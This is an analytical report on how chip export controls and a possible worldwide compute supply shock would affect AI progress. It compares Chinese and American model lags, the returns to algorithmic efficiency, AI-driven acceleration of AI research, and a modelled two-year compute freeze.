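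Z.ai has had a stronger reason to switch since January 2025, when the US put it on a trade blacklist. A year later, it released an image generator, GLM-Image, and said it had trained the model entirely on Ascend chips. Training an image generator takes far less compute than training a frontier language model, so this is weak evidence that Z.ai could train its flagship the same way.

There are also too few Ascend chips. Jeffrey Kessler, then the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's best chip had about 80% of an H100's peak speed, so 200,000 of them would have equaled about 160,000 H100s, less than a tenth of what OpenAI alone was using that December. Some industry estimates were several times higher, partly because Huawei had obtained a large stock of logic dies from TSMC through intermediaries. But those dies still needed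 high-bandwidth memory, which American controls had also made scarce.

### Smaller runs and more efficient models

The clearest sign of scarcity is the size of Chinese training runs. The table shows estimates from Epoch AI, which marks its estimates for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max as speculative.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
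| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| GLM-4.6 | Z.ai | September 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |

Every Chinese run in the table except Qwen3-Max used less than a quarter of the compute that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 more than two years earlier. The runs also grew little. Kimi K2 Thinking used about 24% more compute than DeepSeek-V3 had used eleven months before, while the long-run trend for frontier models was about fivefold growth a year.

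But a lab doesn't need a large stock of chips for runs this small. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on the model beneath K2 Thinking, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. About 2,000 H100s could do that in six weeks for less than $6 million, at $2.74 per chip-hour. OpenAI, which had far more chips, used 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Moonshot could probably have found enough chips for a larger final run, but it may have lacked the compute for the experiments that would justify one and for serving the larger model afterwards.

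Z.ai may also have lacked money. It bought $216 million of R&D compute in a year, not much more than the $190 million that one run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost at October 2026 prices. It couldn't have matched xAI even without export controls.

The labs' statements suggest that experiments and service to customers suffered first. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI could devote huge amounts of compute to next-generation research, while serving customers used up most of his team's. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American labs within three to five years at 20% or less. That same month Z.ai limited daily sales of its coding subscription to a fifth of their previous level because it couldn't serve more users. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model's knowledge of the world was narrower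 than that of its leading competitors because it was trained with less compute.

Labs also got more out of the compute they had. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 have 671 billion parameters but use only 37 billion of them for each token, so training on the same text takes about an eighteenth of the arithmetic it would if every parameter were active. A model that used all of its parameters for each token would be more capable, but not eighteen times more useful. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that commentators attributed R1's low cost partly to engineering under export controls, and cites a compute cost of $294,000 for R1's reinforcement-learning stage. That figure excludes the much higher cost of training V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1.

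Moonshot claims that Kimi K3 has 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Moonshot releases 2.8 trillion parameter Kimi K3*. The company credits a more efficient way of handling long texts and a change in how information moves between the model's layers. If the claim is right, the gain is equivalent to using 2.5 times as much compute, or about seven months of growth for a lab whose compute increases fivefold each year. American labs were improving their methods too, so the gap would have narrowed by less than that.

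### Learning from American models

Chinese labs have also saved effort by training on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot of collecting over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek of collecting over 150,000. If Moonshot's exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens, they came to 17 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the text used to pre-train its K2 model. That is too little to replace pre-training, but it could be very valuable later in training, when a lab needs worked examples of difficult tasks and would otherwise have to pay people or use its own scarce chips to produce them.

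Sources disagree about how much distillation contributed to Kimi K3. The White House official who accused Moonshot of using banned chips also accused it of distilling an American model. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the distillation claim, and some highlighted the model's technical innovations. Moonshot attributes K3's improvement to its original architecture.

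After K3, Chinese developers released no flagship for over two months, only smaller and faster models. The lull followed new measures by American labs against distillation, and the timing led some people to conclude that Chinese labs depended on it. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) treats Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October as a counterexample, since the model improved despite those measures. The release is useful evidence against the claim that Chinese progress is all distillation, but Moonshot could have used data it had collected earlier, and no one outside the labs knows how well the new measures work.

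Even a lab that never distils can learn from the leaders. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which one lab makes an advance and others work out how it was done. OpenAI demonstrated with o1 in September 2024 that reinforcement learning could produce a much better reasoner. DeepSeek, which released R1 about four months later, had to find its own method but no longer had to use compute to find out whether the approach would work.

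### How many months behind?

Researchers measure the gap in time by finding when an American model first matched a new Chinese model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for models whose parameters anyone can download, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights were published, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

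These figures depend on the date used to measure the lag. Moonshot had been offering K3.1 Pro as a service since 23 October, and counting from then reduces the lag to 52 days. But the lag is lowest at release and grows every day until the next model arrives. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It scored 337, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best American model available.

The choice of tests matters more than the choice of date. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five fields, including some that developers can't see in advance. It fitted the results to a model in which the chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the AI's ability and the task's difficulty:

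chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

On CAISI's scale, each 200 points of ability triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 90% of the time, the DeepSeek model would succeed about 42% of the time. CAISI concluded that the DeepSeek model was about eight months behind, while the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen for its own report implied a gap of only two months.

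DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 performed about the same on competition mathematics, with DeepSeek scoring 96% or 97% on each of three tests. On CAISI's private programming test, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models* finds the same pattern across many open-weight models, which lag by eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work.

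Kimi K3's results were similarly mixed. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published. K3 also beat Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' combined score, though they still preferred Fable for their daily work. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well below the leading American models at cyberattack tasks.

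Britain's AI Security Institute measured the gap on such tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier, and on simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. The table shows these estimates alongside two averages from Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities.

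| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3, at release of weights | About 3 months |
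| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release of weights | About 2 months |

The best Chinese models in 2026 appear to have been between two and eight months behind. The two-month figure for K3.1 Pro comes from one index. If K3.1 Pro lags about four months more on private tests, as earlier open-weight models did, the true figure is nearer to six. All these methods compare only released models, and the leading labs have stronger unreleased ones.

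The gap has probably narrowed. AISI measured it at six to ten months through most of 2025. Cloutier and colleagues found that open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, but only five to six months to match the first models that worked well as agents. But CAISI found a fairly steady gap of about eight months. Even if the lag in months stays the same, the difference in ability can grow if progress is speeding up. Percentages can also make the gap look small. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites a Stanford report that put the top models 2.7% apart, in the same month that CAISI found an eight-month lag.

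### Did the controls slow the labs or make them more efficient?

The argument that controls slowed Chinese labs rests on evidence of scarcity. Their runs barely grew in 2025, DeepSeek's attempt to use Huawei chips went badly, and senior people at DeepSeek and Alibaba said they were short of compute. The damage may also build up, because a lab with too few chips turns customers away and so earns less to spend on its next model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term contest between open and closed models as more about economics than ability, because future investment depends on revenue.

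The opposing argument is that the controls forced Chinese labs to become more efficient and gave Huawei a protected market. Bank of America analysts, cited by Tom's Hardware, took K3 as evidence that large-scale pre-training and better architecture could bring big gains despite limited compute. Huawei did benefit, because companies that would have bought Nvidia chips had to consider Huawei's. It is much less clear that scarcity caused the better methods. Any lab gains from getting more out of each chip, and American labs with plenty of chips also use models that activate only some of their parameters. Liang estimated in 2024 that the best Chinese labs needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result. If so, some of their later efficiency gains only closed that gap.

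A lab may respond to scarcity with better methods and still be worse off than it would have been with more chips. The net effect of the controls is unknown, because no one knows what these labs would have built without them. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the first rules took effect, so it can't show whether the lag grew at that point.

A rough calculation does show that something besides compute explains the small gap. Since 2022 the United States has received about 7.2 times as much AI compute as China. With world compute growing 3.3-fold a year, that shortfall is equivalent to being 20 months behind:

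ln 7.2 ÷ ln 3.3 ≈ 1.65 years

The measured lag is less than half of that. Some of the difference comes from chips rented abroad, which China's total leaves out. American compute is also split among several labs and their customers, so a single Chinese lab's shortfall could be larger or smaller than sevenfold. The rest presumably comes from good engineering and from learning what the leaders had already discovered, but the available data don't show how much each contributed.

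### How a worldwide shock would differ

In a worldwide shock, labs would probably respond in many of the same ways as Chinese labs did, including trying hardware they had avoided. DeepSeek's failed attempt to switch to Huawei chips suggests that moving a large run to an unfamiliar chip could delay it by months.

The export controls on Chinese labs came in stages over four years, and Nvidia sold the labs a weaker chip after most of the early rounds. Their chip supply never stopped completely, and their compute stock kept growing, though more slowly than their competitors'. If TSMC's factories stopped, Nvidia couldn't restore supply by designing a weaker chip.

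Rental and smuggling would also help much less if chip production stopped worldwide. When Alibaba rents a cluster in Malaysia, it gets chips that factories are still making for the rest of the world. With no new chips being made, any that one lab rented or smuggled would leave fewer for others.

The greatest difference in a worldwide shock is that the leading labs would have no one ahead of them to copy. When Chinese labs lost access to the best chips, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept running the compute-heavy experiments that showed which methods worked. In a worldwide shock, those labs would also be short of compute for experiments, so they would make discoveries more slowly and followers would have fewer to learn from. The two-to-eight-month lag of Chinese models is therefore a poor estimate of how far such a shock would set back AI, and probably much too low for a long one.

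## How much does slower growth in compute slow AI progress?

A halt in chip supply could leave the world's compute at 38% of its trend level after a year, but AI progress wouldn't necessarily fall behind by the same proportion. Labs also improve their models by finding better training methods, which they can keep doing with the chips they already have. The size of the setback depends largely on how much compute that research needs.

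Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* measures better methods by the compute they save. If a lab needed 100 units of compute to reach some level of capability last year and needs 25 now, its methods have become four times as efficient. A lab that still has 100 units can instead train a better model, one that would have taken 400 units with last year's methods. Researchers call this combined quantity effective compute:

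effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

A freeze in chip supply directly limits training compute. It also limits the experiments that labs use to find better methods, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

### Why progress might be proportional to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that the link between compute growth and AI progress is very strong. They measure progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, developed the measure. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months.

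The argument starts from the assumption that effective compute determines the time horizon. It then adds an equation for how fast methods improve:

yearly gain in efficiency ∝ efficiency^(1 − β) × (experiment compute)^λ

The positive number β measures how much harder each further 1% improvement in methods becomes as methods get better. The number λ measures how much labs gain from running more experiments. The equation leaves out the number of researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that labs have enough people to think of ideas but too little compute to test them.

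If experiment compute grows at a steady rate for long enough, the extra experiments just offset the growing difficulty. Efficiency then grows at λ/β times the rate of experiment compute. If experiments and final runs also keep constant shares of R&D compute, the result is:

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. Both the horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. These growth rates are logarithmic, so half of fourfold yearly growth is twofold yearly growth.

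The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but historical data can't confirm them because many other things, including the number of researchers, also grew exponentially in those years and would fit the same straight line. Whitfill and colleagues added researchers to the equation, using an estimate that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. With researchers included, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But human staff numbers grow slowly, and AI systems that do research could increase research labour much faster.

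### The test on Llama and Qwen models

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the theory on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models used the same methods but different amounts of compute. If the theory is right, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope.

They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. They also ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. Across 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing each family and benchmark its own starting level. The Llama models had all trained on the same text regardless of size, which uses compute inefficiently. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%.

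The slope was 0.454, so ten times as much training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. This supports the assumption that effective compute determines the horizon. But the test held methods constant, so it can't show whether experiments drive better methods. The points level off slightly at the top. A curve that allows for this fits a little better, and would mean that each further tenfold increase in compute adds less than the one before.

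Time horizons may also be an uneven measure of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, tasks got steadily harder as they got longer. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 3 could manage tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. The larger Llama and Qwen models came out later that year, so some of them probably had time horizons between two and 30 minutes, where gains are easier, and the slope of 0.454 may be too steep for long tasks.

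### Where the seven-year delay comes from

Whitfill and colleagues applied their rule to OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information had reported. In that forecast, compute grows at about its past rate until roughly 2028, then more slowly. They assumed that growth would stay at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards, and that the compute a dollar buys would keep improving as it had since 2018.

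On the simple trend, AI agents would be able to complete tasks that take a person a month with 50% reliability in 2029. Slower compute growth would delay this to 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon starts shorter and has further to grow. Suppose horizons grow at full speed for two years and at half speed afterwards. A milestone originally two years away arrives on time, one three years away arrives a year late, and one five years away arrives three years late. Most of the growth needed to reach a one-month horizon at 80% falls in the slow period.

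The length of the delay also depends on the shape of the relationship between compute and horizon. When Whitfill and colleagues used the curve that levels off instead of the straight line, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% grew from two years to seven.

They describe the scenario, a gradual slowdown in one company's spending, as mainly illustrative. A supply shock would stop growth within months, so it would delay near-term milestones too. If deliveries recovered after a year or two, however, it would delay distant milestones less than the gradual slowdown would.

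### The forecast against horizons measured in 2026

The compute slowdown in the forecast starts around 2028, so results from 2026 can test the trend but not the seven-year delay. Horizons have grown faster than the trend. In March, Cotra (2026) calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the trend implied a 50% horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours.

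In March, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and put its horizon at 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Doubling every seven months from Opus 4.5's five hours would have given seven or eight hours by then. Even with a seven-month doubling time, a horizon of 16 hours would grow to one month, or about 167 working hours, by the spring of 2028, about a year earlier than the 2029 date on the simple trend. There is less evidence for 80% reliability, but Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, a secondary source, gives 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos. At the same rate, that horizon would reach one month in about September 2029.

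Anthropic puts the recent doubling time for horizons at four months, which means they grow eightfold a year instead of 3.3-fold. If horizons grew in proportion to compute, compute growth should have sped up just as much. OpenAI's compute and horizons had grown at nearly the same rate up to 2025, so its compute would have had to grow about eightfold a year, but it grew about fourfold. Something other than faster compute growth must explain the acceleration, and reinforcement learning is one candidate.

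The measurements are rough, however. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and from 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos, because METR had few tasks that long. The estimates also depend on the statistical method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that most reasonable alternatives lower the recent 50% horizons, and that many raise the 80% ones.

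METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving quickly on tasks that a computer can check but did worse on tasks that needed judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

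Work inside the labs may also be harder than the benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their own use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Progress has clearly sped up on well-defined software tasks, but the evidence that it has sped up equally in ordinary research work is much weaker.

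### Can researchers make up for missing compute?

The proportional rule depends on the assumption that better methods need ever more experiments. A lab short of chips could instead have its researchers choose experiments more carefully, or test ideas on smaller models. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution. When it is above 1, more of one input can largely make up for less of the other. When it is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

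*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Researchers' pay rose over those years while compute got cheaper. If labs responded by using much more compute per employee, that suggests the two are good substitutes. This approach gave an elasticity of 2.58.

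They then changed what counts as an input. A lab may need to test ideas at close to the size of its latest model, so they counted the number of such experiments it could afford:

number of frontier-scale experiments ∝ research compute ÷ compute used to train the frontier model

Chips got cheaper, but frontier models grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive. With this measure, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. This elasticity can't be negative in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers can't make up for missing experiments at all.

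The two results imply very different benefits from extra research labour when compute is fixed. If compute and labour start out equally important and AI gives a lab ten times as much research labour, the lab's effective research effort rises 4.6-fold with an elasticity of 2.58 but doesn't rise with an elasticity of zero.

The data can't show which is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff counts include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every lab's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Denain and Wu's later estimates suggest that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D as on final runs in 2024. Getting the ratio wrong by the same factor every year wouldn't change the results, but a ratio that changed over time could, especially for the experiment-based estimate.

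Labs could still improve their methods during a freeze, even if the elasticity were zero. If research compute and the size of frontier models both stop growing, a lab can run as many frontier-scale experiments as before, but it can't speed up progress by adding researchers. On this view, experiments require more compute over time because frontier models keep growing, and a freeze would halt both trends.

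### How much compute past innovations needed

Most published methods started with small experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each one's original paper. The experiments that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could do in a little over a day.

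Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under a limit on compute. Either capping each innovation at the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or limiting researchers to the computing speed of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation because they were more efficient ways of doing the same calculation. Some of these still needed many chips for a brief test. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

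During a supply shock, labs would have far more compute than a typical innovation requires. Barnett found that the compute used for a typical innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. The lab in the earlier example has a million H100-equivalents and spends 48% of its compute on experiments and other R&D, so it could run about 6,000 experiments of that size in a year.

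Barnett's results overstate how easy research would be without more compute. He counted only the experiments reported in successful papers, leaving out failed attempts and most of the large tests that show whether an idea still works in a bigger model. He also counted every innovation equally, although a few, such as the transformer, matter far more than the rest. His sample excludes the leading labs' unpublished methods and everything after pre-training. The results are good evidence that small experiments can produce useful ideas, but much weaker evidence that a lab could keep up its present pace without more compute.

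Some methods also help only when a lab scales up. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example. A lab trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP and the next, a year later, with 3 × 10²⁵. Matching the second model with the old methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. But if the lab had stayed at 10²⁵ FLOP, the new methods might have done only as well as the old ones with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a 2.5-fold gain. Past rates of improvement therefore probably overstate what labs would achieve if their compute stopped growing. Davidson thinks the correction is small, because labs compare their methods every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time.

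### How much recent progress came from better methods?

Estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from about threefold to 60-fold. The lowest comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covers pre-training up to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) put results from many benchmarks on a single scale and estimated a gain of about sixfold a year. The highest comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), which estimates the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing level of capability.

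The table shows what share of the growth in effective compute each estimate would explain if training compute grew fivefold a year.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Share of growth due to methods |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 41% |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 44% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 53% |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 63% to 72% |

The estimate by Whitfill and colleagues has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2-fold to 37-fold, so it is compatible with nearly everything in the table. MIRI's figure is high partly because it measures catching up, and followers can learn from the leaders.

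Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish likewise wrote on X that better methods reach higher capability with the same compute or less, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

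*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that McCandlish also clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning. So Anthropic advanced the frontier with training runs no more than a fifth the size of Grok 4's, the largest on public record. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and one reply to backslashN suggests that the Mythos and Fable models may have used more compute.

Other figures in Kaplan's post show how much models can improve after pre-training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, even though GPT-4.5 had the better pre-training result. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so better methods alone don't account for all of these gains.

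Kaplan's figures are strong evidence that progress doesn't require ever-larger final runs, but they don't show that labs could have made the same progress with fewer chips. At October's rental price, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $190 million, or 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Most of that spending went to R&D, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic may have found better methods because it could afford so many experiments.

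Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses whether methods would have improved more slowly without the boom in data-centre construction. The shares in the table don't show this. Even with 70% of progress coming from better methods, a compute freeze could stop nearly all progress if those methods depend on growing experiment compute, or only 30% of it if they don't. The record of Chinese labs doesn't settle the question either, because they could learn from competitors with more compute.

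### AI systems that do AI research

AI can now do much of the work of AI research, which gives a lab more research labour without more staff. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 assessing how much this speeds up AI R&D. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks.

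Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other labs' models. But Tadepalli argued that R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. The two claims are partly compatible, because R&D compute includes experiments as well as training runs.

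The speed-up in research labour must be much larger than the speed-up in progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasoning. If AI doubles overall progress while training compute grows no faster than before, methods must be improving two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally for finding better methods, and compute doesn't change:

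speed of improvement in methods ∝ √(research labour)

Labour must then have increased four to nine times, the square of two to three. Cotra raises this to about ten times to allow for ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a 12-fold speed-up. Earlier, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that making engineers 1.6 times as fast sped up overall progress by only 15% to 20%.

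In a supply shock, AI researchers could make progress depend less on compute by choosing experiments more carefully, stopping unpromising ones sooner and writing code that gets more work from each chip. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to speed up the same program, which trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A lab's own code is presumably much better optimised to start with, so it would gain far less, but even doubling its speed would be equivalent to doubling the lab's chips.

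Better methods also let a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers can then find still better methods. According to Whitfill and Wu, this loop could accelerate progress without any new hardware, but only if labour can replace experiments and ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If researchers need more experiments to make progress, adding AI researchers soon makes almost no difference.

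If AI systems generate many more research ideas but testing them still takes compute, compute becomes the main limit on progress. A lab with ten times as many ideas and the same number of chips has to leave most of its ideas untested. The AI systems doing the research also run on chips, so after a shock they would compete with experiments and customers for the same fixed supply.

One Anthropic project supports both views. In April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. This suggests that cheap experiments can produce promising methods, but labs still need large ones to find out which methods work.

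METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), so outsiders can't judge how much weight to give this finding. METR also studied a company whose compute was growing fast, so its finding is a poor guide to what would happen if that growth stopped. Anthropic lists a sudden fall in the supply of compute among the things that could slow AI progress dramatically, though it considers a stall unlikely.

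### A two-year freeze

Suppose a lab's best model has a 50% time horizon of 16 hours when the lab's compute stops growing for two years. Normally, the lab's training and experiment compute would each grow fourfold a year and its methods would become 3.5 times as efficient each year, so effective compute would grow 14-fold a year. With the slope from the Llama and Qwen test, the horizon would grow by a factor of 14^0.454, or about 3.3, each year.

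Efficiency keeps growing 3.5-fold a year during the freeze if better methods depend only weakly on compute, but its growth gradually slows if they depend on it strongly. If λ and β are both about 1, which is roughly consistent with the estimate of λ/β that Whitfill and colleagues cite, a fixed amount of experiment compute adds the same amount to efficiency each year instead of multiplying it. Efficiency then rises from 1 to about 2.25 after one year and 3.5 after two, so the lab takes two years to make the gain it would normally make in one.

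| Case | Gain in efficiency | Growth in training compute | Horizon after two years | Progress lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 12-fold | 16-fold | 176 hours | – |
| Freeze, weak link | 12-fold | None | 50 hours | 13 months |
| Freeze, strong link | 3.5-fold | None | 28 hours | 18 months |

Without a freeze, the lab reaches a one-month horizon in about two years. Even with a weak link, it loses 13 of the 24 months, because about half of its normal growth came from larger training runs and the rest from better methods. A strong link adds only about five months to the loss.

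The proportional rule is better suited to a lasting slowdown than to a short freeze, because it describes how fast progress is once compute has grown steadily for a long time. For a freeze, it would give a harsher answer, with the horizon stuck at 16 hours, since zero growth in compute would mean zero growth in everything else. But methods keep improving for years after compute stops growing, only more and more slowly.

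The lab could reduce the loss by reallocating its compute. If it had been spending 12% on final runs and 48% on experiments and other R&D, it could swap the two shares and make its last run four times as large. With a weak link, that would raise the horizon from 50 hours to 94 and cut the loss to about six months. With a strong link, running experiments on a quarter of the usual compute for the full two years would slow the improvement in methods, but the horizon would still reach 37 hours instead of 28. The lab would do even better if it kept running experiments for most of the freeze and made the swap near the end.

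AI researchers could change the result too. If they doubled the pace at which methods improve, a lab with a weak link would reach 156 hours with the freeze and 548 hours without it, so it would still lose about nine months. If the lab were short of experiments rather than ideas, the same AI researchers might add almost nothing to the 28 hours.

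## How should a forecast allow for a possible supply shock?

Most forecasts of AI compute extend recent growth and assume that chips keep arriving. A forecaster can use such a path as the no-shock case, estimate how likely a shock is and how much delay it would cause, and combine those estimates with the path. Checking the no-shock path first makes sense, because an error there can easily matter more than the allowance for a shock.

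### Two forecasts without a shock

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, cites forecasts that supplies of energy, chips and data would allow the largest training runs of 2030 to use 125 times as much compute as today's. That is growth of about 2.6-fold a year over five years. The report also gives a figure of about 3,000-fold growth over the same period if the recent rate of fivefold a year continued.

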